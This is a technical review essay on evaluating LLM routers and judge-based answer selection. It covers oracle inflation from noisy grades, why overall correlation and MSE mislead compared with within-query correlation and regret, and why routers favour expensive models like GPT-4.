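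A later version of Chen's paper reports that the inflation occurs on only 113 of the 500 MATH-500 queries, where it averages about 16 points. On most of the others, at least one model was right in all 30 runs, so luck could not raise the top score.

The later version also examines the assumption that the models' runs are independent. The single-run oracle would score 50% if the two models in the first example always succeeded and failed together, and 100% if one succeeded exactly when the other failed. Success rates alone are consistent with both cases. In Chen's recorded runs, however, the oracle's score on every benchmark was within 0.3 points of the value expected if runs were independent.

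*The Capability Frontier* reaches a similar conclusion with 21 models, 16 benchmarks and ten runs per query. It reports that taking the highest average from ten or fewer runs inflates the oracle's accuracy by up to 8.7%. In the simplest case, the inflation falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. The paper uses two corrections, one that extrapolates from how the oracle's accuracy falls as runs are added and one that fits a statistical model of each query's topic and difficulty. The extrapolation is somewhat risky because the square-root pattern appeared only after about 50 runs in the paper's own simulations. After correction, the oracle still averages 88.8%, against 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark.

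So most of the gap remains after allowing for noise, but a router may still be unable to close it. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, and a model that doesn't know the answer may choose the same option every time. By luck, it would then have a true success rate of 1 on about a quarter of the questions. If 11 models guessed this way independently, at least one would be right every time on 96% of the questions, and Chen's method would count all of that as reproducible. A router would have no way to identify that model from the question. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes the general point that an oracle gap shows only that different models get different queries right, not that any rule applied before the models answer could pick the right model. The paper adds that one router's failure doesn't prove that every router would fail, since another might use better signals.

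### The ten-run check

*The Routing Plateau* tested whether noisy grades could explain the gap between the oracle and the best router on Nine-by-30k, its benchmark of nine models. It sampled ten answers from each model per query and counted the model as correct if a majority were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 0.827 to 0.817, which left about 93% of the gap to the best router's original accuracy. The paper concludes that noise in single grades is not the main cause of the gap.

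The 7% that disappeared is not directly comparable to Chen's much larger 36% on MATH-500, because the two studies estimate different quantities. Chen's ceiling is the expected success rate of a router that always knew the best model. An oracle based on majority grades measures the share of queries on which some model is right more often than not, so it counts a 60% success rate as 100% and a 40% success rate as 0%.

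The table shows the difference for two independent models with the same success rate, if six correct answers out of ten make a majority.

| Success rate of each model | Single-run oracle | Majority-of-ten oracle | Best a router can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With success rates of 0.4, the majority oracle is too low, and with 0.6 or 0.9 it is even higher than the single-run oracle it was meant to correct. These errors can offset each other over a whole benchmark, so a fall of one point doesn't rule out a larger inflation.

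A closer comparison with Chen would average the ten grades for each model and then take the highest average. This would still miss some of the inflation, because the highest of several averages is itself slightly too high. In Chen's data, using 10 runs instead of 30 lowers the estimated inflation on MATH-500 from 3.5 points to 3.0.

The benchmarks, models and starting points also differ, so no single figure gives the share of the gap that is noise. But none of these studies suggests that most of the gap is noise. Chen's estimates of the share are highest for queries that at most 3 of the 11 models answered correctly on a single run, where the share on MATH-500 is still only 43%.

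### When the grades themselves are wrong

Repeated runs average out luck in the answers, but not a consistent error in the grading. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) had four Gemma 4 models of different sizes answer 51,689 queries. One of the four models also judged every answer. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and MedQA for medicine, Garg and Sagtani could also compare the letter each model chose with the official answer.

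For every model on MMLU, the judge marked fewer answers fully correct than exact matching did, by 11 points for the smallest model and 24 points for the largest. On MedQA, the judge underrated the two smaller models by 5 and 8 points and overrated the two larger ones by about 6 points each. Garg and Sagtani think it rewarded confident, well-organised medical prose even when the model chose the wrong letter.

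Because these errors differ between models, they distort the comparison. On MMLU, switching from the smallest model to the largest raises accuracy by 15.9 points when scored by the judge, but by 28.9 points when scored with the official answers. On MedQA, the judge overstates the gain, at 50.7 points compared with 40.4.

Exact matching has problems too. Garg and Sagtani limited MMLU answers to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 65% of the answers reached the limit. The exact-match figures leave out answers in which their program couldn't find a chosen letter, which were 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. These omissions don't explain the disagreement over MMLU, however. If every omitted answer counted as wrong, the largest model's accuracy would fall from 82.1% to about 78%, and the smallest model's from 53.2% to about 47%. The largest model would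 still lead by about 31 points, roughly twice its lead under the judge's grades. A router trained on those grades would therefore learn to send too few MMLU questions to the largest model.

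## Which measurements show whether scores are good enough to choose with?

Two common ways to evaluate a predictor are the mean squared error and the correlation between predicted and true scores, each calculated over every pair of a query and a candidate in the test set. Even with perfectly reliable grades, a predictor can do well on both just by distinguishing easy queries from hard ones, while still choosing badly among the candidates for each query.

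### Query averages and candidate deviations

A candidate's score on a query is the average score of all the candidates plus that candidate's deviation from the average. If four answers to a question average 0.70 and one scores 0.75, that answer's deviation is 0.05. The average is the same for every candidate on the query, so only the deviations affect which one the system selects.

The mean squared error splits in the same way. For a query with K candidates, let eᵢ be the error on candidate i and ē the average of these errors. Then

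MSE = ē² + (1/K) Σ (eᵢ − ē)².

The first term, the error in the query average, made up about 98% of Predictor B's MSE.

Correlation has the same problem. Take one easy query and one hard one, with two answers to each.

| | True score | Predictor C | Predictor D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy query, answer 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Easy query, answer 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hard query, answer 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
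| Hard query, answer 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.01 | 0.425 |
| Correlation over all four answers | | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Correct choices | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Predictor C is never off by more than 0.10 but picks the wrong answer both times, while Predictor D picks the right answer both times even though it rates the harder query as the easier one.

The overall correlation r is a weighted sum of two other correlations:

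r = r_b·√(B_p·B_v) + r_w·√(W_p·W_v).

Here r_b is the correlation between predicted and true query averages. The *within-query correlation*, r_w, is the correlation between predicted and true deviations from those averages. B_p and B_v are the shares of the variance in predicted and true scores that lie between queries, and W_p and W_v are the shares within queries. Predictor C's within-query correlation is −1, the worst possible, but it hardly affects the total correlation because only 3% of the variance is within queries.

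### Measures of the choice itself

Top-1 accuracy and regret depend only on which candidate the system selects. *Mean regret*, the average regret over the test queries, can rank selectors very differently from top-1 accuracy. Suppose there are two candidates for each of 100 queries, and the better one leads by 0.01 on 80 queries and by 0.30 on the other 20. Selector X chooses wrongly on half of the 80 near-ties and is right on the rest of the queries. Selector Y chooses wrongly on half of the 20 wide-margin queries and is right on the rest. Y has the higher top-1 accuracy, 90% to X's 60%, but its mean regret is 0.03, compared with 0.004 for X.

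| | Selector X | Selector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices at margin 0.01 | 40 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Wrong choices at margin 0.30 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Mean regret | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Recovered gain | 88% | 12% |

Y has much higher top-1 accuracy than X, but it loses 7.5 times as much quality. Top-1 accuracy counts each of X's 40 flips as a full mistake, though each flip reduces the quality the user gets by only 0.01.

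*Recovered gain*, in the last row, is the selector's improvement over random choice as a share of the oracle's improvement over random choice. If V is the average true score of the selected candidates, then

recovered gain = (V_selector − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random),

which is the same as 1 minus the selector's mean regret divided by the mean regret of choosing at random. Random choice would lose 0.034 per query here, so X recovers 1 − 0.004/0.034, or 88%. Recovered gain helps in interpreting a low mean regret, which could come from a skilful selector or from candidates that hardly differ.

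When grades are either right or wrong, every mistake loses 1, so mean regret is 1 minus top-1 accuracy, provided that picking any of the tied best candidates counts as correct. Some evaluators, such as Landesberg, instead break ties for first place at random in both the predicted and the reference scores. If five of 11 models answered correctly, a router that picked one of the five would get credit only one time in five.

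*Concordance* measures how well a selector orders the candidates. *The Routing Plateau* takes every pair of models in which one answered a query correctly and the other did not, and defines concordance as the share of these pairs in which the router gave the correct model the higher score. Equal scores count as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Knowing which queries are easy doesn't raise concordance, because both models in a pair answer the same query.

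But many of the pairs may not involve the model that the router picks. If only one of 11 models answers a query correctly and the router ranks it second, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, but the router still picks a wrong model. If five models answer correctly and the router ranks one of them first and the other four last, only six of the 30 pairs are in the right order, but the choice is correct. Pooling the pairs also gives the second query three times the weight of the first.

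The *tie rate* is the share of candidate pairs on the same query that receive equal predicted scores. The number of queries on which two or more candidates tie for the highest score is also useful, because the system has to choose between those candidates at random or by an arbitrary rule.

### A judge with a moderate correlation

Landesberg calculated most of these measures for a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer separately, from 0 to 100. The system selected the highest-scoring answer, and Landesberg evaluated that selection using a reference score stored with each answer.

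| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | not given |
| Within-query correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Recovered gain | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |
| Pairs with tied judge scores | 66.5% | not given |

Guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 25%, so the judge added less than 7 points. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts, as did 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula for r, these shares mean that the judge's ability to tell answers to the same prompt apart contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. That correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge's deviations from each prompt's mean score had been pure noise, and only 0.63 if they had matched the reference deviations perfectly.

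Landesberg also sketches a proof that the overall correlation can't determine the recovered gain. For any overall correlation between 0 and 1, one can construct data with that correlation and either a low or a high recovered gain.

The within-query correlation is a better guide. Suppose that the true and predicted deviations follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, and that there are no ties. An answer that the judge scores one standard deviation above the query average is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above it in true quality. The expected advantage of the judge's top answer is therefore ρ times that of the truly best answer, so the recovered gain equals ρ, however many answers there are. For this judge, that would be 27%. The actual figure was 21.0%, and Landesberg attributes the difference to ties and to scores that don't follow the normal model. (Ties may also have lowered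 the within-query correlation itself, so their full cost could be more than 6 points.)

The judge probably produced so many ties because its scores bunched at certain values, not just because it used only about 20 different scores. If scores were spread evenly and independently over 20 values, two answers would tie only 5% of the time. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a small public sample of related data and found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

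Landesberg reports that at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. The judge was mostly removing weaker answers and leaving the final choice to chance, so top-1 accuracy could not have been much above 50% even if the best answer had always been among those tied. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly produced far fewer ties but did not always improve selection among four.

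### Five judges compared

To check that this wasn't peculiar to one judge, Landesberg had five others score answers to the same 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-query correlation | Tied pairs | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
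| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-query correlation for every judge. The recovered gain was always within about 6 points of the within-query correlation, which is consistent with the simple normal model. The tie rate was much less informative about the recovered gain. Claude Sonnet 4 tied slightly more often than Gemini-2.5-flash but recovered twice as much gain.

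Still, the overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as the recovered gain, while the within-query correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. So the overall correlation may be adequate for picking the best of several judges when they all score the same answers. But it's a poor predictor of how much any of them will improve the selection. Gemini-2.5-flash, for example, has an overall correlation of 0.47 but recovers less than a quarter of the possible gain.

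### How an obviously bad answer improves the results

The data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four answers.

Adding a bad candidate can raise the recovered gain without improving the selection, because it lowers the average quality of a random choice. Landesberg's judge gave the same top score to four answers, which averaged about 0.74 in quality although the best was 0.90, so its recovered gain is zero. If a fifth answer of quality 0.05 is added and the judge correctly rejects it, the system still picks at random from the original four, and its regret stays at 0.16. But picking at random from all five would average only 0.60, so the recovered gain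 rises to 47%.

In Sood's sample, the judge's tie-aware concordance was 0.684 across 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, but all of the excess over 0.5 came from 20 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. The judge preferred the other answer in 18 of these pairs and tied in two. In the remaining 29 pairs, it tied 21 times, was right four times and was wrong four times, for a concordance of exactly 0.5. These pairs are too few to show that the judge had no ability to separate similar answers.

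A test set should contain candidates about as similar to one another as those the system will choose among in actual use. If some of the candidates in actual use are terrible, it is reasonable to count avoiding them as a benefit.

### Why recalibration barely changed the choice

*Recalibration* can often fix a judge whose scores are consistently too high or too low by converting its scores to match reference labels. One method, isotonic regression, finds the curve that best fits the labels without ever decreasing. If answers the judge scored at 0.85 have an average quality of 0.75, the curve converts 0.85 to about 0.75.

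Landesberg tried this on the five judges. On average, it raised the overall correlation by 23%, while the recovered gain fell by 0.3 points. A curve that always rises can't change which answer has the highest score, but one with flat stretches can turn two different scores into a tie, which could cause a small change like this one.

Adding answer length to the recalibration did change the order. The recovered gain rose by 2.6 points, but among pairs with untied scores, the judge's preference agreed with the reference 3.7 points less often. Landesberg explains that length broke ties without tracking quality, but if that were entirely true, the recovered gain should not have risen, because the system was already breaking ties at random. Length probably predicted quality slightly better than chance but less reliably than the judge's own preferences, so using it to break ties improved the selection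 and lowered the average agreement.

Recalibration is much more useful for estimating averages. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used it to compare the average quality of five model configurations on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. With reference labels for only 5% of the sample, the method ordered pairs of configurations correctly 99% of the time. Without recalibration, the usual 95% confidence intervals missed the true average in all 50 repetitions. Recalibration can also change which candidate a router picks when the router subtracts prices from its scores.

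### What the reference scores represent

The reference scores are a weak point of the judge study. Landesberg takes them as given from an earlier project and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality. That project appears to be Landesberg and Narayan's, which used GPT-5 to produce its reference labels. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge, but according to Sood, the documentation for the public sample lists the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the labels.

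If that is also true of the 5,000 prompts, the correlation of 0.47 measures how well a small model agreed with a large one and is not direct evidence about human preferences. It would help explain why GPT-5.2 did so well, since its scores would have been compared with those of a closely related model. It would also fit the result of a separate test on 40 prompts, in which GPT-5 scored the answers one at a time and recovered 79.8% of the possible gain.

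Noise in the labels also inflates the oracle, which makes the share of the gain recovered look smaller than it is.

Landesberg's general point doesn't depend on these labels, however. On 512 math problems with answers marked right or wrong, a judge had an overall correlation of 0.38 and a within-query correlation of 0.30. It recovered 30% of the possible gain. The two correlations were closer here because only 30% of the variance in the labels was between problems.

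### Margin bands and intervals

Developers should report both top-1 accuracy and mean regret, and break them down by margin. For instance, they could group queries into those with margins below 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.20, and above 0.20. For Selectors X and Y, this breakdown would show that all of X's mistakes were on near-ties, while all of Y's were on queries where the choice mattered.

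Sorting queries into bands requires reasonably accurate margins, which one right-or-wrong grade per model can't give. If each model has answered each query several times, an evaluator can use some of the runs to sort the queries and the rest to calculate regret. If the evaluator used the same runs for both, queries on which one model got lucky would end up in the wide-margin bands, and that luck would count as regret when the selector chose another model.

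Each result also needs an interval that treats the prompt as the unit of sampling. Answers to one prompt share its difficulty, so four of them carry less information than answers to four separate prompts. Landesberg drew 5,000 prompts at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats and keeping all four answers to each prompt together. Landesberg did this 1,000 times, recalculated every measure on each sample, and used the middle 95% of the results as the intervals in the table.

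Counting pairs as if they were independent can make a result look far too precise. Sood formed 111,400 pairs from only 480 answers, and warns against calculating ordinary confidence intervals from them. (Most or all of these pairs also mix answers to different prompts, so they don't test selection within a query.)

To compare two selectors, an evaluator should calculate the difference between them on each resampled set of queries. This cancels out much of the random variation caused by which queries were drawn. *The Routing Plateau* used paired tests of this kind and found no significant differences in accuracy among its top five routers.

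### Measuring wasted money

Lai and colleagues measure *overpayment*, the waste that regret in quality leaves out. An affordable model is acceptable if its score is within a set tolerance of the best affordable score. A router overpays if it selects an acceptable model when another acceptable model costs less.

The overpayment rate is the share of queries on which this happens. Like top-1 accuracy, it doesn't account for the size of each mistake, so wasting a hundredth of a cent counts the same as wasting a dollar. It would be useful to report the average excess cost as well.

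A low overpayment rate can also be misleading, because a router that picks an unacceptable model isn't overpaying by this definition. When Lai and colleagues tested Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model, with no budget limit, it overpaid on only 2.6% of MixInstruct queries. But judging by their figures, only about 45% of its choices were acceptable, so the overpayment rate has to be read alongside the regret.

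Noisy grades are a problem here too. With one run per query, the two models with success rates of 95% and 55% would get the same grade on about 54% of queries. If the better model costs more, a router that always picks it will appear to overpay on those queries.

### The threshold in quality-neutral cost

*Quality-neutral cost* (QNC) is the lowest cost at which a router is at least as accurate as the strongest single model, divided by the cost of using that model for every query. Lai and colleagues calculate it by running each router at 100 different budgets and recording its accuracy and average cost at each. A QNC of 0.90 means that the router matches the strongest model for 90% of the price. If the router never reaches that accuracy, it has no QNC.

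*LLMRouterBench* has a similar measure, the percentage saved without losing accuracy. It is also undefined for a router that is less accurate than the best single model.

Under these measures, a router gets no credit for saving money by answering badly, but a tiny difference in accuracy can decide whether it gets a good result or none. The table shows this for several routers that Lai and colleagues tested on RouterBench. The first two columns are from their main experiment, which used 40% of the data for training. The last two are from repeats with more training data and different test sets.

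| Router | Peak score, 40% training | QNC, 40% training | QNC, 60% training | QNC, 80% training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedLLM | 0.8056 | 0.975 | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| CausalRouter | 0.8056 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| EquiRouter | 0.8055 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.879 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.8054 | 1.000 | not tested | not tested |
| MLPRouter | 0.8054 | none | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| kNNRouter | 0.8049 | none | none | none |
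| MIRT | 0.8043 | none | 0.887 | 0.962 |

In the main experiment, Clef-Flash and MLPRouter have the same peak score to four decimal places, but only one of them has a QNC. kNNRouter also has no QNC, though its peak is only 0.0007 below the highest in the table. Even with 20,000 test queries, an accuracy near 0.805 would have a standard error of about 0.003. The error in the difference between a router and the strongest model would be smaller, because both are tested on the same queries, but a gap in the fourth decimal place is still very weak evidence that a router has failed.

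MIRT had no QNC in the main experiment, but it had the lowest QNC of all the routers tested when 60% of the data was used for training. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training data. Even so, someone who saw only one of these experiments could form the opposite view of MIRT from someone who saw only the other.

Averaging over repeated runs doesn't solve the problem if the average leaves out the runs with no QNC, as it does in Lai and colleagues' method. A router that usually misses the target could then have a good average based only on the few runs that reached it.

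Plotting accuracy against cost for every budget would be more informative, as would reporting the cost of reaching several targets, such as 98%, 99% and 100% of the strongest model's accuracy. Lai and colleagues also report the area under the quality-cost curve, which can be computed for every router. With 80% of the data used for training, kNNRouter had a larger area than MLPRouter (0.768 against 0.762), although only MLPRouter had a QNC.

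Thresholds are just as unreliable when operators use them to decide what to deploy. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) imagined an operator who promises to keep the error rate below one limit and the share of queries answered above another. The operator tests many routers and deploys the cheapest that meets both limits. On new queries from RouterBench, 32% of the deployed routers missed at least one limit. The cheapest router that passes the test often does so narrowly and partly by luck.

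When Hu and colleagues required routers to clear both limits by 5 percentage points and chose the safest of the cheaper ones that did, failures fell to about 7%. They then applied the same margin to cautious bounds from resampled queries instead of to the measured values. Fewer than 1% of deployments failed, but the routers cost more to run, and the operator found one to deploy in 86% of cases, down from 92%.

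## Why do routers pick the wrong model?

On RouterBench, several routers send almost every query to GPT-4 once the budget allows it. GPT-4 is the strongest and most expensive of the benchmark's 11 models. Lai and colleagues compared these routers with an oracle that picks, for each query, the cheapest model with the best recorded result. The oracle chose GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

Routers might pick the wrong model for at least three reasons. Small random errors could reverse the order of closely matched models. Routers could inflate the scores of some models regardless of the query. Or the query might not contain enough information to predict which model will answer it correctly.

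The cause may also depend on the kind of mistake. Picking a model that fails when another would have succeeded is a different error from paying for a more expensive model than the task needs.

### Small random errors

In February 2026, *When Routing Collapses* attributed this pattern to small errors that reverse the order of the candidates. In their November revision, Lai and colleagues say instead that near-ties between candidates make a router's choices unstable but don't explain why those choices favour expensive models.

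Lai and colleagues tested this with artificial scores that were equally likely to be too high or too low. The more expensive of two equally good models came out ahead 50.0% of the time on three benchmarks and 50.6% of the time on MixInstruct.

The result had to be close to 50%, because two equally good models each win half the time when the errors are symmetric. So the experiment illustrates an argument but provides no evidence about the errors real routers make.

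The argument is still useful because we can use it to predict where queries would go if the errors were random. Suppose that six of the 11 models, including GPT-4, answer a query correctly, all at different prices, and that random errors decide which of the six comes first. The router will overpay five times out of six, so random errors can waste plenty of money. But it will pick GPT-4 only one time in six. A router that sends nearly every query to GPT-4 must therefore make errors that favour GPT-4.

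### A small offset in favour of strong models

Lai and colleagues then kept the random errors and added a small offset to each model's scores. The offsets favoured the models that had done better on the training queries. Finally, they randomly shuffled these offsets among the models 200 times. The table shows how often the more expensive model was preferred.

| Benchmark | Offsets that follow capability | Shuffled offsets |
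|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 79.3% | 48.7% |
| MMR-Bench | 78.1% | 49.2% |
| MixInstruct | 73.9% | 50.2% |
| RouterEval | 68.4% | 50.1% |

Shuffling leaves the size of the offsets unchanged, so the preference must come from which models receive them.

Let b be the offset in favour of the more expensive of two equally good models, and let s again be the standard deviation of the difference between the errors in their predicted scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the router picks the more expensive model with probability Φ(b/s). It does so 79% of the time when b is about 0.82s. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, s is about 0.071 and this offset is about 0.058. The figure for RouterEval corresponds to a smaller offset of about 0.48s.

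An offset of 0.058 also changes how often the router picks the wrong model when one model is better than the other. If the cheaper model is truly better by 0.05, random errors alone would put the wrong model first 24% of the time, and the offset raises this to 54%. If the expensive model is better by 0.05, the offset lowers the error rate from 24% to about 6%.

However, winning 79% of comparisons with one rival is not enough for a model to get nearly all the queries. If errors are independent, a model with this advantage over each of ten equally good rivals would come first only about 37% of the time. If it won 97.6% of comparisons with each rival, it would come first about 86% of the time. One of the trained routers Lai and colleagues examined favors one model this strongly.

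### What the scores of trained routers contain

Lai and colleagues split each trained router's scores into two parts, a model's average score over all queries and the difference between its score on a particular query and that average. They then measured the preference for expensive models using the full scores and using each part alone.

They did this for four types of router. The regression router predicts each model's score. The kNN (*k nearest neighbours*) router averages each model's results on the most similar training queries. The ranking router learns from pairs of models, and the classification router predicts the best model directly.

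| Type of router | Full score | Model averages only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| kNN | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

For the first three types, nearly all of the preference comes from the averages. A router that used only the averages would rank the models in the same order for every query, so with enough budget it would always pick the same one. The regression router is close to this, because its query-specific part lowers the preference by only one percentage point, compared with 16 points for the kNN router.

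The ranking router favours expensive models slightly more than the kNN router does, which is difficult to reconcile with the February explanation. The ranking router trains on comparisons between models, so its preference can't come from a mismatch between predicting scores and comparing candidates.

Lai and colleagues checked several other causes. They gave all the models equally variable scores, because a model with more variable scores might come first too often, but the preferences were still 98.0% for regression, 80.5% for kNN and 84.5% for ranking. Replacing predicted prices with the real ones made little difference on three benchmarks and somewhat more on MMR-Bench. Three routers still used GPT-4 much more than the oracle did when tested on the same queries they had trained on, so the problem is not only a failure to generalise to new queries.

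The budget determines which models the router may use. Even if the scores stay the same, a larger budget can allow the router to use an expensive model that already had the highest score.

A preference for expensive models wastes money only when a cheaper model is just as good. The overpayment rate is the share of queries where this is the case, multiplied by the rate of overpaying on those queries. In MixInstruct, a cheaper model is just as good on only 14.2% of queries, which limits how often a router can overpay, even though the offsets produced a 73.9% preference for expensive models.

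### How routers acquire the preference

Regression routers have this preference because their predictions stay close to each model's average. Suppose GPT-4 answers 80% of all queries correctly and a cheap model answers 65%, and both would almost certainly get a particular easy query right. If the router can't detect that the query is easy, it minimizes expected squared error by predicting the two averages, 0.80 and 0.65. GPT-4's predicted score is then 0.15 higher, even though the two models are almost equally likely to answer this query correctly.

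Similarly, a kNN router's estimates move closer to each model's overall average as it averages over more training queries. Lai and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods steadily strengthened the preference for expensive models.

A ranking router learns only from pairs in which one model did better, unless its developers specify how to handle ties. GPT-4 wins most of those pairs, so the router learns to score it highly in general. The router then applies that high score to queries where the models tie, although its training included no evidence for preferring GPT-4 there.

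Classification routers have a weaker preference for the most expensive model because each label must be a single model. When several models are right, a fixed rule chooses among them, and that rule needn't favour the most expensive one.

Routers can even favour the cheapest model. Garg and Sagtani trained routers on labels in which the smallest model was by far the most common answer. On 3,000 test queries from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, always choosing that model would have been right 79.3% of the time. All three versions of their router matched this accuracy and almost never identified the queries that needed a larger model. Accuracy stayed within 0.03 points whether the routers used all 13 input features, only those based on length, or only the others, so they were effectively ignoring the query.

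This preference caused a different problem from the one GPT-4 caused on RouterBench. The router saved money but scored only 54.1% on MMLU and 39.2% on MedQA, while Garg and Sagtani report achievable accuracy of about 82% and 83%.

*Breaking the Tie* (October 2026) still attributes routing collapse to noise. It proposes training the router on how well each model does across a group of similar queries, instead of on whether the model succeeds on one query. The paper reports better accuracy than competing routers on mathematics, coding and inference.

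That contradicts Lai and colleagues less than it might seem to, because noise in the training labels is different from random error in the final scores. When the labels are noisy, a router has more trouble learning how queries differ, so it may rely more on each model's average. Noisy labels could be one cause of a constant preference. An improvement in accuracy doesn't establish this, though, because better labels could help in other ways.

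### When favouring the strongest model is correct

A strong preference for GPT-4 isn't always a mistake. When two models get the same grade by luck, a perfect predictor would still score the better one higher. If the better model is usually the more expensive one, the predictor will strongly favor expensive models on recorded ties without making any errors.

So the preference figures for trained routers probably include some correct judgments. The comparison with the oracle has the same problem, because the oracle's choices are based on actual results, including those where a cheap model got lucky.

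The selection rule also contributes, because these routers pick the model with the highest predicted score within the budget and ignore any remaining differences in price. If GPT-4's predicted score is 0.801 and a cheap model's is 0.800, the rule picks GPT-4. Some overpayment would remain even if every predicted score were exactly right.

Preferring the stronger model can also be a router's best choice when it has limited information. Suppose the expensive model is better than the cheap one by 0.10 on average, and this lead is normally distributed across queries with a standard deviation of 0.20. The cheap model is then better on 31% of queries.

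If a router predicts the lead as well as its information allows, the predicted lead still averages 0.10, but its standard deviation is only 0.20κ, where κ is the correlation between the predicted and true leads. The router picks the cheap model when the predicted lead is negative, which happens on a share Φ(−0.10/(0.20κ)) of queries.

| Correlation between predicted and true lead | Queries sent to the cheap model | Average regret |
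|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.039 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.040 |

With a correlation of 0.25, the router sends nearly 98% of queries to the expensive model, and its regret is almost as high as if it had ignored the query. This happens even though its predictions are right on average and no other rule could make better use of its information.

In this example, the router's errors are large and favour the expensive model on the queries where they matter. When the cheap model is better by 0.10, the router predicts on average that the expensive one is better by about 0.09, an error of about 0.19.

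Missing information can therefore produce a constant preference, so the two explanations partly overlap. Missing information also explains why removing the preference can lead to worse choices. Lai and colleagues found that removing the model averages made routers less likely to favour expensive models, but often more likely to choose a model that gave a worse answer.

### Many routers reach about the same accuracy

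If missing information is the main problem, very different routers should run into similar limits. *The Routing Plateau* tested 21 routing methods, including classifiers, kNN routers, and routers trained on comparisons, on five benchmarks. Each method could use several *encoders*, the models that turn a query's text into numbers for the router.

The top five methods on each benchmark differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. On RouterBench, the top 15 were within 0.23 points of each other. A simple kNN router had the second-highest average accuracy. But even the best combination of method and encoder was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

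*LLMRouterBench* likewise found that many methods performed about equally well, and that several recent routers did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

The individual RouterBench results suggest that the choice of router adds little to accuracy there. IRT-Router scored exactly 80.27% with four of its six encoders, and another method, TagRouter, got the same score with three of its five. The most likely reason is that all seven combinations sent every query to the same model, presumably GPT-4. If so, always using that model is at most about a quarter of a percentage point less accurate than the best combination of method and encoder in the study, which scored 80.51%.

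### Failures on hard queries

The routers did much worse on hard queries, which *The Routing Plateau* defines as those answered correctly by at most three models or 30% of the pool, whichever is greater. On RouterBench, hard queries made up 13% of the total but accounted for 64% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

| Benchmark | Hard queries as a share of all queries | Share of the oracle gap from hard queries | kNN accuracy on hard queries |
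|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 13.2% | 64.1% | 47.8% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14.0% | 64.8% | 34.0% |
| R2-Bench | 16.0% | 68.0% | 48.4% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 8.5% | 53.3% | 33.1% |
| EmbedLLM | 43.2% | 80.7% | 44.4% |

Some of this concentration follows from the definition, because there are more ways to pick a wrong model when only a few are right. Single-run luck also inflates the oracle's score most on these queries. A comparison with random choice is more informative. On Nine-by-30k, with nine models, a random pick would be right on at most a third of the hard queries, and the kNN router was right on 34%. On RouterBench, a random pick would be right on at most 27%, and the kNN router was right on 47.8%, so it had learned something useful, though that may be only that GPT-4 is usually the best guess.

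Learned routers had no clear advantage over kNN on hard queries. They were also no better at ranking correct models above incorrect ones, with concordance at most 0.006 higher than kNN's on any benchmark.

*The Routing Plateau* also compared the models that routers picked with the models that answered correctly. The routers mostly picked the strongest models, and their choices changed little on hard queries, although correct answers to those queries were spread more evenly across the pool. According to the paper, this is evidence that routers learn which models are good in general but much less about individual queries.

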